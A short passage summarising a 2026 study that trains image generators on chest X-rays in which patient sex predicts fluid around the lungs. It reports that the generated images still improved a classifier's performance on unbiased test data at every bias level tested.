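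The generator may also learn the bias it is supposed to remove. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests this by training image generators on X-rays in which the patient's sex strongly predicts fluid around the lungs. Adding the generated images still improved the classifier's performance on unbiased test data at every level of bias tested.
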